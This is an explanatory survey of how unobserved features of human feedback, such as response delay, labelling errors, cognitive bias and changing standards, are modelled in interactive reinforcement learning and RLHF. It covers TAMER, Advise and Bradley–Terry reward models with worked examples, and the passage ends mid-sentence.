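# Modelling the hidden properties of human feedback in interactive machine learning

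## What human feedback is and what it leaves out

Human feedback is information a person gives a computer system about how well it is behaving. Engineers rely on it when they cannot write the goal as a formula. Most people can recognise a polite answer or a well-parked car, but few could define either in code. So a person acts as the system's teacher, watching it and praising it, scolding it, rating it or picking the better of two attempts, and the system changes its behaviour in response. Companies that train language models pay people to do this and call them annotators. The idea is older than those models. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021) names Cobot, a software agent whose many users jointly supplied its rewards, as one of the first such systems.

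Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, asked people to train a virtual dog on a three-by-three grid of tiles. The dog starts at the lower left, and the house is at the upper right. A path runs up the left side and along the top, and the other four tiles are a garden the dog should avoid. The dog's policy is the rule it uses to pick a move on each tile, and the teacher wants a policy that takes it up, up, right, right. After each move, the teacher sets a slider that ranges from an electric shock through scolding, doing nothing and praise to a few treats. A signal like this, which marks behaviour as good or bad, is evaluative feedback. If the teacher instead watched recordings of two walks and said which was better, that would be a preference comparison.

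The learner receives praise as a number, such as +0.5, and cannot tell from the number alone which step the teacher had in mind or whether the teacher was paying attention. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) formalises this by making every signal depend on a "feedback state", which includes the person's condition, such as how much they know or how tired they are. A hidden property is any feature of how feedback came about that the learner does not observe.

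### Praise read as reward

The easiest approach is to ignore all this and treat the teacher as part of the environment. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that most of these systems come from, the learner receives a number called the reward after each action and looks for the policy that collects the most reward in the long run. Points in a video game work well as reward, and praise seems similar.

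Human feedback isn't simply a reward for the learner to maximise, as the dog example shows. Suppose the teacher gives +1 for every good step and −1 for every bad one. The dog gets four rewards for walking home, and then the task ends. But it could also go up twice, right, down through two garden tiles, and left onto the tile where it started. That loop gives it four rewards (leaving the garden counts as a good step) and two punishments, for a net score of +2, and the dog can repeat it. If each later step counts for 10% less than the one before, circling forever is worth about 4.1 and going home about 3.4, so a learner that maximises reward will keep circling and never enter the house.

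Real teachers do set this trap. In their first experiment, Ho and colleagues had 39 people rate every possible move on the board, and 36 of them gave a positive total around that loop. The average total was +1.20, where a single signal could range from −1 to +1. Most of these people also thought dogs could weigh praise against scolding, as 92% said a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all. In a second experiment, with one dog that improved over eight simulated days, 24 of 37 people still gave the loop a positive total at the end.

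*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, a longer 2019 study by Ho, Cushman and colleagues, tested whether the slider's labels were responsible. Of forty new participants who could choose only physical signals, such as a shock or a biscuit, 36 produced a loop with net positive reward. Of another forty who could use only words, 35 did. The researchers concluded that people use praise to say "that was the right move", and do not think of it as a reward for the learner to collect. *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (2020) describes how people failed to teach simple, live reinforcement learners a trail on a board of this size, because the learners often found such a loop and stayed in it.

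Reading praise as "right move" would get the dog home with only some teachers. In the 2015 data, Ho and colleagues found 17 people whose feedback fitted that reading and another 17 who praised any step that kept the dog on the path, even one leading away from the house. Most of the second group had described the task correctly beforehand but meant something else by praise.

### The feedback model

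A learner therefore needs some assumption about where signals come from. Written out, that assumption is a feedback model:

p(signal | behaviour, what the teacher wants, hidden property)

A feedback model gives the probability of each possible signal, given what the learner did, what the teacher wants and whatever the learner cannot see. The learner uses the model to infer what the teacher wants. It starts with several candidates, and each signal raises the probability of those that made the signal likely. In the dog example, the candidates are whole policies. Ho and colleagues described a learner that multiplies the initial probability of each policy by the probability of every signal so far under that policy, then picks the move with the most support across the candidates. In the simplest version, the teacher rewards a move that matches the target policy and punishes one that doesn't.

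That simple form doesn't allow for the teacher pressing the wrong button, so we add the probability of this error as a hidden property. Suppose the learner assigns a 50% chance to "up" being right on the first tile, and is then praised once. It can handle the error rate in three ways.

The learner can assume a fixed error rate. If it assumes 10%, the probability that "up" is right rises to 90%. This takes little computation, but if the true rate is 40%, nothing in the calculation will show that the assumption is wrong.

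The learner can estimate how often feedback is wrong by checking earlier signals on moves where the right answer is already clear. If 6 of 20 such signals were wrong, the estimated error rate is 30%, and the learner can be only 70% confident in the same praise. But it needs some way to find out which signals were wrong.

The learner can instead average over the possible error rates. If 10% and 40% are equally plausible, one praise for a move gives a 75% probability that the move is good. A second praise raises this to 87%, compared with 99% for a learner that assumes a fixed 10% error rate. Averaging accounts for uncertainty about the teacher, but it takes more computation and requires a prior guess about which error rates are plausible.

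### Comparisons, reward models and RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made preference comparisons the usual feedback for training language models. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) traces the method's roots to economics, philosophy and optimal control. The policy here is the language model, and its behaviour is the text it writes.

The standard pipeline starts from a model that can already follow instructions. Developers have it write two answers to the same prompt, and annotators choose the better one. The developers then use these choices to train a second network, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. In this last stage the reward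 model stands in for the annotators, who never see most of the answers, so any mistake the developers made about how people choose becomes part of what the language model is trained to maximize.

Getting from choices to scores takes a feedback model, and the default is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two options, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × [r(A) − r(B)]))

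The number β is the rationality parameter, and it sets how reliably choices follow reward. Take two walks by the dog whose rewards differ by 1. At β = 0 the teacher picks the better walk 50% of the time, which is a coin toss. At β = 1 the figure is 73%, and at β = 3 it is 95%. (Papers on RLHF often use the same letter for the strength of the penalty on drift, an unrelated quantity.)

*RENEW* (2026), which uses the method to repair learned simulations of an environment, describes the usual way to fit a reward model. Each pair carries a label for the preferred option, or 0.5 for a tie, and training adjusts the model's scores to minimise the total cross-entropy. For each choice, the cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that choice. With β = 1 and a reward difference of 1, it is 0.31 if the person chose the higher-scoring option and 1.31 if they chose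 the other. Only the product of β and the reward difference enters the formula, so developers can set β to 1 and let the scores stretch or shrink to fit.

The default model is convenient, but it leaves out a good deal about people. It assumes that every annotator chooses according to the same underlying scores, and that mistakes are random, most common when the options are close, and never biased towards an irrelevant feature. With one β for the whole data set, it also treats hurried and careful annotators as equally reliable, and questions about probability and manners as equally hard to judge.

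*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) disputes the assumption that annotators' mistakes are random. Its leading example is an old one from psychology. People read about Linda, who was a politically active student, and most judge it more probable that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Collecting more labels does not remove an error that most people share. If three annotators in four prefer the wrong answer, the Bradley–Terry fit at β = 1 will score it about 1.1 higher than the right one, and a larger sample will only make that estimate more precise.

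Their remedy is to estimate β separately for each comparison. A language model estimates how likely the annotator's choice is to reflect a cognitive bias. The higher that likelihood, the closer β is to zero and the less the comparison counts. In tests where biased choices outnumbered sound ones by three to one, models trained this way picked the unbiased answer more often than models trained without the correction. However, Horter and colleagues constructed these choices from test questions about known biases rather than collecting them from annotators. They also estimated β using information from outside the preference data, namely the language model and about 20 labelled examples of each bias. The method would not correct for a bias that nobody has catalogued.

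### How untrained people teach

Long before RLHF was applied to language models, there was evidence that ordinary people do not give feedback in the way reinforcement learning is designed to use it. Most designers of trainable agents had treated a person's feedback exactly like any other reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006) tested that assumption with a video game in which 18 people taught a simulated robot, Sophie, to bake a cake. Sophie could move around a kitchen, pick things up, put them down and use one thing on another. At any moment the teacher could use the mouse to send her a reward between −1 and +1. The teacher could also click on an object first to mark the reward as being about that object, although the learning algorithm did not use this information. Participants earned $5 to $10, depending on how far Sophie got with the cake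 on her own afterwards.

All but one of the 18 succeeded, so a learner can misread its teacher and still learn a small task. Misreading may do more to slow training than to prevent success. MIT Media Lab's *Sophie’s Kitchen* page reports that people's strategies greatly influenced how long training took.

On average, 69.8% of the teachers' rewards were positive, and positive rewards already outnumbered negative ones in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was doing much right. Reinforcement learning treats the sign and size of a reward as a measure of how good the behaviour was. If a teacher gives +0.5 just to encourage the robot, the learner credits whatever it was doing, even if that was pointless. Several participants said they thought the robot would learn better from praise. Thomaz and colleagues also considered that people may have given up on negative rewards because these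 rewards produced no visible reaction, and their data do not distinguish between the two explanations. The surplus of positive rewards may also depend on people being free to choose when to respond. When Ho and colleagues had people rate every possible move of the dog, the average signal was −0.03, not significantly different from zero.

People also used reward to indicate what Sophie should do next. The instructions described the messages as feedback, but 15 of the 18 people rewarded the empty bowl or tray while it was still on the shelf. Sophie had not yet used it, so the message could only mean "use this one". For eight people, fewer than half of the rewards about an object concerned the last object she had used. Ordinary reinforcement learning always applies a reward to the current situation or the last action, so praise meant to make Sophie pick up the bowl would instead reinforce whatever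 she had just done, such as putting down the flour. People also respond late, which can credit a later action than the one they meant, and the learner cannot tell an early signal from a late one by the number alone.

Feedback also changed over time. In the study by Thomaz and colleagues, the rate of feedback averaged 0.77 rewards per action and rose through the first three quarters of the session, although the researchers had expected people to tire and give less. In interviews, people said they had come to realise their feedback was working. Many also stopped clicking on objects once they noticed that it made no difference. Ordinary reward is stationary, meaning that the same action in the same situation always gets the same reward. These signals depended on the teacher's current picture of the learner, so praise could increase because the teacher had changed, even if the learner's cooking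 had not. In the eight-day dog experiment, Ho and colleagues saw rewards for correct steps shrink as the dog improved. The results don't conflict, because the first study counted how often people responded and the second measured how strongly, but a learner designed for steady praise would be wrong in both.

Eighteen people and one game are a thin basis for estimating how common any of these habits is. They are enough to show that a single number can carry a verdict, a hint or encouragement. Later researchers have taken up hidden properties like these mostly one at a time:

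- People respond some time after the behaviour they are judging.
- They make mistakes, and a mistaken signal looks just like a correct one.
- They often say nothing, and silence means approval from some teachers and disapproval from others.
- Their praise for a move depends on what the learner has already shown it can do.
- In comparing two stretches of behaviour, they may be judging how good the decisions were and not how much reward came of them.
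- A choice between two options does not show how strongly the person prefers one.
- Different annotators want different things, and pooled labels do not show who wanted what.
- People tend to favour answers that flatter them or agree with them, even when the answers are poor.
- Sometimes a person gives a rating without having any settled preference behind it.

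## TAMER: feedback that arrives late

Because people respond late, a fast-acting learner that applies each signal to its latest action will often credit the wrong one. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) described TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"), a learner that allows for this lag. Several later systems extend TAMER or use it as a baseline.

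### Predicting what the teacher will praise

TAMER assumes that the teacher has a rule, H(s, a), for how much praise or punishment action a deserves in situation s. The learner uses supervised learning to estimate this rule, fitting a model, Ĥ, to examples of its own actions labelled with the teacher's signals. When a signal arrives, the learner adjusts Ĥ to shrink the difference between the predicted and actual feedback. It takes the action with the highest predicted feedback.

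TAMER chooses each action using only the immediate feedback it predicts. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the learner has to work out which of many earlier actions earned a reward that came at the end of the game. Knox and Stone argued that an attentive teacher has already done this work. Someone who praises a move in Tetris is judging how it will affect the rest of the game, so the learner doesn't need to add up future praise.

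This would get the virtual dog out of its loop, because the calculation leaves out the positive total for the whole circuit. But the dog still might not reach the house with the teachers who praised any step along the path.

TAMER also skips every step that gets no feedback. If it recorded silence as zero, its estimate for a well-praised action would fall as soon as the teacher stopped pressing buttons, even though the teacher may be distracted or may have left satisfied. However, skipping these steps discards any information the silence did carry.

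Knox and Stone suspected that teachers raise their standards as the learner improves, so they fitted the model with a method that updates after every signal and can adjust as those standards change. They also found that the learner did not need to try actions at random. If the learner takes an action the teacher dislikes, the teacher punishes it until the predicted feedback for that action falls below the prediction for another, which the learner then tries.

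### Dividing one signal among several steps

When a learner acts less than once a second, the teacher can respond to each action before the next one, so TAMER doesn't need to model the delay in feedback. At several actions a second, the teacher can't do this, so Knox and Stone used a probability density f(x) to model the delay x between an event and the teacher's signal about it. William Hockley's 1984 measurements of response times in visual search tasks guided their choice of density. They always set it to zero below 0.2 seconds, reasoning that nobody responds faster than that.

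Suppose a signal arrives now, and some earlier step began t₂ seconds ago and ended t₁ seconds ago. Its credit is the area under the density between those two times:

credit = ∫ f(x) dx, from x = t₁ to x = t₂

Each step's credit is the probability that the teacher was responding to that step. The credits for a signal add up to 1 because TAMER assumes that each signal targets exactly one step.

In one of their tests the learner acted about every 150 milliseconds, and Knox and Stone used a Uniform(0.2, 0.6) density. That makes every delay from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds equally likely and rules out all others, so the density is 1/0.4, or 2.5 per second, inside the range. If the signal arrives just as a step ends, the last four steps get these credits:

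| Step | Time before the signal (seconds) | Part inside 0.2–0.6 (seconds) | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest | 0 to 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Second newest | 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Third newest | 0.30 to 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.375 |
| Fourth newest | 0.45 to 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.375 |

The learner describes each step by a list of numbers called features, and Ĥ is a weighted sum of them. To use a delayed signal h, it first blends the features of the recent steps in proportion to their credits. Calling the blend x̄, the weights w and the step size α, the update is

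error = h − w · x̄

w ← w + α × error × x̄

Suppose a car pushed left for the two older steps in the table and right for the two newer ones, and the only features are "pushed left" and "pushed right". The blend is 0.75 left and 0.25 right. If both weights start at zero, the step size is 0.1 and the teacher sends +1, the weight for pushing left rises by 0.075 and the weight for pushing right by 0.025. A learner that ignored the delay would have added the whole 0.1 to the weight for pushing right. If the teacher meant to praise the left push, TAMER still gives a quarter of the praise to the wrong action, but over many signals the intended action should end up with the higher weight.

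In terms of the feedback model, TAMER averages over the hidden delay but doesn't learn about it. The designer sets the delay's probability density, and the credit each step receives depends only on its timing relative to the feedback. If the teacher gives negative feedback and the window contains one step the learner already rates highly and another it rates badly, TAMER doesn't use those ratings to treat the bad step as the likelier target.

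Knox and Stone accepted that the single-target assumption would sometimes be wrong, but they expected little harm because the credit is spread over neighbouring steps anyway. That seems fair for a teacher who praises a whole manoeuvre. The argument is weaker for the people who rewarded Sophie's bowl before she had picked it up, because the density can credit such a hint only to something she had already done.

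### Tetris and Mountain Car

Nine people trained TAMER to play Tetris. Each did two practice runs, and Knox and Stone reported results from the third. By the third game of that run, the learners were clearing an average of 65.89 lines. The autonomous methods in the comparison, which learn from the game's score alone, had cleared no more than about five by then. Most of the teachers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game, saying they did not think they could improve the learner further.

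The autonomous methods eventually did far better. One genetic algorithm cleared almost no lines in its first 500 games but reached 586,103 lines per game after 3,000. So a person can teach decent play very quickly, but the result stays about as good as the teacher's judgment of moves.

The test with 150-millisecond steps was Mountain Car, in which a simulated car between two steep hills has to rock back and forth to build enough momentum to reach the top. Nineteen people each trained three learners for 20 attempts per learner, and the first learner was for practice. Knox and Stone compared the results with Sarsa, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that learned from a penalty of one point per time step. They tuned one version of Sarsa for the best total over 3 attempts and another for the best total over 20.

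On average, TAMER beat the 3-attempt version of Sarsa throughout. It beat the 20-attempt version for the first five attempts, after which the two performed about equally. Learners trained by the five best teachers stayed ahead of both versions, while those trained by the five worst did somewhat worse than the 20-attempt version. Over the whole run, TAMER had the better cumulative score because it wasted less time early on. The four teachers with no background in computer science did at least as well as the other fifteen.

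Neither test measured how much the delay density helped. Knox and Stone did not use it in Tetris, where the learner made less than one move a second. They used it in Mountain Car, but compared TAMER only with Sarsa, not with a version of TAMER that credited the latest step.

### When the teacher is waiting to see what happens

Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) tested the density more directly in *Deep TAMER*. They replaced the weighted sum of features with a neural network that takes screen images as input, and nine people each spent 15 minutes training it to play the Atari game Bowling. Six of the nine trained a learner that bowled better than they did.

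They kept the idea of a delay density and compared two versions. One was a gamma distribution that Knox and Stone had given as an example, with most of its weight under a second, and the other was uniform up to four seconds. The uniform version worked better in a test with two groups of nine and eight teachers. This was probably because people waited to see how many pins fell before giving feedback, so the feedback came two to four seconds after the throw. The gamma density gives only about 1% of its credit to anything more than two seconds old, while the uniform density gives more than half.

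So most of the delay in Bowling came from waiting for the game to show a result, not from reaction time. A density taken from laboratory measurements of response times would be wrong for any task where people wait for an outcome.

A wide density also has drawbacks. The game ran at about 20 steps a second, so a window of nearly four seconds covered some 76 steps, and each got a little over 1% of the credit. Feedback came about once every 25 steps, so a typical step fell inside the windows of three signals.

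Deep TAMER also changed how the learner uses the credits. TAMER compares the signal with one blended prediction for the whole window. Deep TAMER treats the signal as a label for every step in the window separately, and uses the credit as a weight:

loss for one step = credit × (Ĥ(s, a) − h)²

Warnell and colleagues thought separate losses were closer to the idea that feedback is about individual actions, but these losses can make the learner unlearn correct predictions. In the car example, the learner might already predict +1 for pushing left and −1 for pushing right when the teacher sends +1 for the left push. TAMER's blended prediction is 0.5, so at a step size of 0.1 the estimate for pushing right rises by 0.0125. With separate losses and the same effective step size, the estimate for pushing left already matches the feedback and doesn't change, while the estimate for pushing right is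 off by 2 and rises by 0.05, four times as much as under TAMER.

Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, had this kind of problem when they trained Deep TAMER to walk clockwise round a room in Minecraft. The credit windows of successive signals overlapped, the learner could turn both left and right, and it got stuck turning back and forth. Two of the researchers did all the training, so the problem was not caused by inexperienced trainers.

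### One fixed offset

The simplest alternative is to choose a single delay and shift all feedback back by that much. COACH, which treats feedback as a judgement relative to the learner's current behaviour, uses a delay of six steps, or 0.2 seconds. Deep COACH, a neural-network version by Arumugam and colleagues, uses one step, which lasted just over a second in their set-up. Both versions also give some credit to steps before the one the delay selects, which makes the exact choice of delay less important. At Deep COACH's decay rate, the step before the selected one gets 35% as much credit as the selected step, and the step before that gets about 12%.

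*GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) also used fixed offsets. Teachers gave continuous feedback by hovering a mouse over a scale, and the learner added it to the game's own reward. Zhang and colleagues considered a constant delay a reasonable assumption when feedback never stops. After trying it themselves, they shifted the feedback by two seconds for a bowling game and by one second for two maze games, finding treasure and hide-and-seek.

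These settings differ by a factor of ten, and a wrong one can assign feedback to the wrong steps. At COACH's pace of 30 steps a second, if a teacher is a tenth of a second slower than expected, every signal lands three steps off target. With a density, the right step still gets some credit as long as the delay falls within the range, but many wrong steps get credit too.

The delay can depend on the person as well as the task. Zhang and colleagues gave 50 teachers cognitive tests before the training, including one of reflexes. In hide-and-seek, the fastest-moving of the games, people with quicker reflexes tended to train better learners. The researchers thought this was probably because these people's feedback lined up better with the actions they were judging. GUIDE used the same offset for everybody, and a separate offset for each person might narrow the gap.

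With feedback from all 50 people, GUIDE's success rate in the maze games was up to 40 percentage points higher than that of a version of Deep TAMER adapted by Zhang and colleagues. But GUIDE also learned from the game's reward, which the adapted Deep TAMER did not use, so the result doesn't show that a fixed offset works better than a density.

### Ignoring the delay

In *DQN-TAMER*, Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018) studied what happens without correcting for the delay. They used simulated teachers, which let them set the delay exactly. The learner moved through an eight-by-eight maze, and the simulated teacher gave +1 when a move brought it closer to the goal and −1 otherwise. The feedback arrived immediately 30% of the time, one step late 60% of the time and two steps late 10% of the time.

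Adding this feedback to the maze's own reward made a standard algorithm called DQN learn better when the feedback arrived without delay. With the delay, the learner did only about as well as plain DQN, which is unsurprising given that 70% of the signals landed on the wrong step. Arakawa and colleagues wrote that ignoring the delay can make feedback harmful, but their maze results show only that it became useless.

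The paper's own method, DQN-TAMER, keeps two estimates, one of long-run reward from the maze and one of the teacher's feedback, and picks the action with the highest weighted sum. The weight on the feedback estimate shrinks over time, so the learner follows the feedback early on and relies on the reward later. The feedback estimate assumed that delays of zero, one and two steps were equally likely. This was wrong, but DQN-TAMER still outperformed the other methods. The test was fairly gentle, because the assumed range of delays was correct and only their probabilities were wrong. The maze reward could also make up for some of the errors.

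### Real-time feedback in 2025 and 2026

Recent work on live feedback has focused more on other hidden properties than on better models of delay. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) re-examined the ratings from GUIDE's 50 teachers and found that people often gave very different scores to nearly identical behaviour at different times. This fits Knox and Stone's suspicion that standards shift during training. Ji and Chen therefore compared each rating only with others from the same five-second window. Each window holds ten ratings, which makes 45 pairs, and the higher-rated moment in a pair counts as preferred if the scores differ by more than 5% of the full range. They then fitted a Bradley–Terry reward model to the pairs and used it to continue training after the teacher had left.

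Pref-GUIDE beat GUIDE in all three games with the 15 teachers who had scored best on the cognitive tests. With all 50 teachers, it did slightly worse than GUIDE in the treasure hunt. A version in which the 50 separate reward models voted on each pair did best overall. But Pref-GUIDE doesn't handle lag in a new way. If a rating refers to something that happened a second earlier than the learner assumes, the resulting comparison will be between the wrong moments, even if the windows are short.

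*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) deals with delay by asking the teacher about it. The teachers supervise a machine and take over the controls when it goes wrong. This feedback differs from praise, but it can come late for similar reasons, such as when people get distracted or wait to see whether the machine will recover. If the teacher grabs the wheel just before the car hits a tree, the learner sees how to avoid a tree but not how to stay on the road.

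Zhu and colleagues measured how much late takeovers reduce a learner's performance, using a simulated humanoid robot and a simulated expert. Given equal amounts of data, a standard learner scored 4,165 when the takeovers were prompt and 3,343 when they were late. They then had human experts supervise a car in a driving simulator and rate afterwards how late each takeover was, from 1 (a minor mistake) to 4 (the car had already crashed or could no longer avoid crashing). They chose a coarse scale because people are bad at giving exact figures.

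The learner uses these labels to compare stretches of driving. A stretch that made a tolerant supervisor step in must be worse than one that an equally tolerant or stricter supervisor let pass. On a simulated highway, the car crashed or left the road in 34% of runs with this method and 85% with the standard one. When the researchers replaced the experts' own labels with the level of tolerance they had been told to aim for, the figure was 58%. Much of the benefit therefore came from people reporting their actual delay. The improvement was smaller at a simulated intersection, from 45% to 40%.

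### Late verdicts in RLHF

Feedback can also arrive late in language-model training. A person may take minutes to judge an answer, and automatic code tests and large judging models can be slow too. The system knows which answer each verdict is about, so it doesn't have to guess from the timing. But training continues in the meantime, so the policy may have changed since it wrote the answer.

Raj (2026), in *Retroactive Advantage Correction*, proposed a way to use these verdicts without making training wait. The system scores each answer at once with a fast, rough method and updates the model on that basis. When the slow verdict comes in, it adds a correction to the advantage in the next update. (The advantage is how much better an action is than what the current policy would achieve on average.) The correction is

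age discount × probability ratio × (slow score − fast score)

The probability ratio is the current model's probability of producing the old answer divided by the probability under the model that wrote it, capped at 1. Suppose the fast score was 0.2 and a verdict of 0.8 arrives 25 updates later. With Raj's default settings, the age discount is about 0.975. The correction is about 0.59 if the model is still as likely to give that answer, and about 0.29 if it is now half as likely.

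Raj proved that, under certain assumptions, these corrections add up on average to what the system would have received without any delay. The tests were very small. The headline result, a 47.9-fold reduction in bias, comes from an artificial problem with three states and two actions. The average reduction was about 18-fold across several random problems of that size, and 4.65-fold with 20 states and eight actions.

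Raj also ran a check on 500 real prompts, with one reward model as the slow judge and an untrained scorer as the fast one. The check involved no language model training and no human participants. With a constant delay, the correction reduced the error by a factor of 1.38. With random delays, the error barely changed and was slightly larger in one of the two cases, although the corrected scores pointed in the right direction more often than the uncorrected ones. Applying each correction to the score of a later, unrelated prompt may have contributed to the weak results. The total can then be correct even when individual answers get credit that belongs to others, which is the mistake TAMER's density was meant to reduce. Raj left a full RLHF training run for future work.

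## Advise and its successors: feedback that is sometimes wrong

TAMER estimates which action a signal was about, but it can't allow for a teacher who pressed the wrong button. *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) describes a learner called Advise that can. After an action, the teacher may label it "right" or "wrong", and Advise assumes that every label is correct with the same probability, C. It also assumes that the teacher knows the best action, and that mistakes arise between what the teacher means and what the learner receives. Advise doesn't model delay and, like TAMER, skips any step without feedback.

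### From labels to a policy

Suppose the learner starts with a 50% chance that an action is right, and the teacher then labels it "right" r times and "wrong" w times. If the action is right, the probability of those labels is C^r × (1−C)^w. If it is wrong, the probability is (1−C)^r × C^w. Bayes' rule gives

P(action is right) = C^r (1−C)^w / [C^r (1−C)^w + (1−C)^r C^w]

Dividing the top and bottom by C^w (1−C)^w leaves only the difference Δ = r − w:

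P(action is right) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1−C)^Δ)

With C = 0.8 and Δ = 2, this is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94. The result is the same for two praises and no criticism as for ten praises and eight criticisms. But a ten-to-eight split should raise doubts about C, because a teacher who is right 80% of the time should give about 14 matching labels out of 18. Advise takes C as given, so it doesn't revise C in response to the split.

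Griffith and colleagues also assumed that the teacher has just one best action in mind for each situation. Praise for one action then counts against the others, and the score for an action becomes

C^(its own Δ) × (1−C)^(sum of Δ over the other actions)

The learner is also learning from the game's own reward. It uses Bayesian Q-learning, which keeps a probability distribution over the long-run reward of each action and can therefore estimate how likely each one is to be the best. Advise multiplies these estimates by the feedback scores. For example, a car that can push left, push right or coast might have two net praises for pushing left, while its own experience favours pushing right:

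| Action | Δ | Feedback score (C = 0.8) | Learner's own estimate | Product | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push left | 2 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.128 | 80% |
| Push right | 0 | 0.04 | 0.70 | 0.028 | 17.5% |
| Coast | 0 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.004 | 2.5% |

If C were 0.5, all three feedback scores would be equal and the learner would follow its own estimate. Like TAMER, Advise never adds up praise as reward, so it avoids the virtual dog's loop.

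### Pac-Man and Frogger

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise in a Pac-Man game on a five-by-five board and a Frogger game on a four-by-four board. They simulated the teacher using a hand-made list of the best action in every situation, so they could set how often it gave a label and how often the label was right. They compared Advise with three methods that turn each label into a positive or negative number.

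Each score below is a method's gain in reward over the same learner without a teacher, as a share of the maximum possible reward over 300 games. When the teacher labelled every action correctly, Advise scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, while the best of the other methods scored 0.58 and 0.16. When the teacher labelled half of the actions and was right 80% of the time, Advise did better in Frogger (0.22 against 0.09) but worse in Pac-Man (0.13 against 0.25).

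Advise's clearest advantage was in avoiding harm. Its worst result in eight tests was −0.01, whereas each of the other methods at least once did much worse than having no teacher, and one fell to −2.87. The comparison slightly favoured Advise, because it received the true value of C while the other methods kept settings that the researchers had tuned on perfect feedback.

Nobody knows C in advance for real people, so Griffith and colleagues tested wrong values when the true one was 0.8. Assuming 0.55 made the feedback almost useless, since two net praises then give only a 60% probability that an action is right. Assuming 1.0 sped up learning in both games. The researchers recommended erring slightly on the high side, but warned that overconfidence can produce a poor policy when feedback is rare, because there may be no later labels to correct an early mistake.

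One NIPS reviewer of *Policy Shaping* worried about errors that follow a pattern. For example, someone training a rat to pull a chain is deliberately inconsistent, rewarding it first for approaching the chain, then only for touching it, and finally only for pulling it. Griffith and colleagues replied that such feedback would still guide exploration and that the learner would then learn the right behaviour from its own experience of reward, but this works only when the task supplies a reward.

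In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) tested the method in Pac-Man with 26 people. The participants' labels led to better play than those of a simulated teacher based on one winning strategy. Cederborg and colleagues suggested that the participants may not have discouraged the learner from exploring other ways to win. So a label that looks wrong by the simulated teacher's standard can be good advice.

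### Estimating each teacher's error rate

Cruz, Magg and colleagues (2019), in *Improving interactive reinforcement learning*, tested how much harm wrong advice does when the learner doesn't allow for errors. A simulated robot had to wipe a table and move a cup out of the way, and an artificial trainer sometimes told it what to do next. The robot did not weigh the advice by its reliability, although some versions ignored a fixed share of it.

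When a trainer gave advice on a quarter of occasions and was right 75% or 80% of the time, the results were hardly better than with no advice. At 95% accuracy, they were close to those with perfect advice. More frequent advice made little difference, and at 75% accuracy it slightly lowered the reward. A single bad suggestion could end the attempt with a penalty, which probably made errors unusually harmful. Advise can make better use of a trainer who is right 80% of the time because it adds up several labels before reaching high confidence.

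Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, extended Advise to several teachers and estimated C for each of them during learning. They used expectation-maximisation (EM), a procedure that alternates between guessing the hidden answers and re-estimating the error rates. If P is the current probability that an action is the best one, the new estimate for a teacher is

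C = (P × praises + (1 − P) × criticisms) / (praises + criticisms)

Suppose a teacher has praised an action eight times and criticised it twice, and the learner is 90% sure that the action is best. The new C is 0.74. This changes P, which changes C again, and the learner repeats the procedure until the values stop changing. It averages the results over the situations it visits to get one C per teacher.

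P also depends on what the learner has found out from the game's reward. The method needs this because the learner can't tell from the labels alone whether eight praises out of ten came from a good teacher judging a good action or from a teacher who is usually wrong judging a bad one.

In Pac-Man, Yamagata and colleagues used eight simulated teachers with C spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.9, each responding to 20% of actions. The estimates of C converged to the true values, and the learner improved faster than one that assumed C = 0.8 for every teacher. A teacher with C = 0.2 was about as useful as one with C = 0.8, because the learner could reverse that teacher's labels.

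### Wrong labels in preference comparisons

When language models are trained on human preferences, there is usually no game score to check the annotators against. The Bradley–Terry model allows for mistakes, but treats them as extremely rare when one option is much better. If the rewards differ by 10 and β is 1, the modelled probability of a wrong choice is about 1 in 22,000, but people misclick more often than that.

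Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, corrected for this when they trained simulated robots and Atari players from people's comparisons of short video clips. They assumed a 10% chance that the person responds at random:

P(A preferred to B) = 0.9 × (Bradley–Terry probability) + 0.05

Their reason was that people have a constant chance of error, which doesn't shrink to zero as the difference in reward grows. Under this formula, the predicted probability of a wrong choice never falls below 5%. If someone picks the option that scores 10 lower, the cross-entropy is about 3 instead of 10, and the choice has almost no effect on the scores.

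Christiano and colleagues said the change helped in early experiments, but they published no test that removed only this change, and they did not estimate the 10% from their contractors' labels. On most of the Atari games, human labels did about as well as error-free simulated labels or slightly worse, and often matched a simulated set that had 40% fewer labels. Labelling errors may explain the shortfall, but so may disagreement between contractors and the uneven rates at which they worked.

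Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, corrected the training loss instead. DPO, or direct preference optimisation, trains a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. Chowdhury and colleagues assumed that each label has the same probability ε of being the wrong way round, and replaced the usual loss L with

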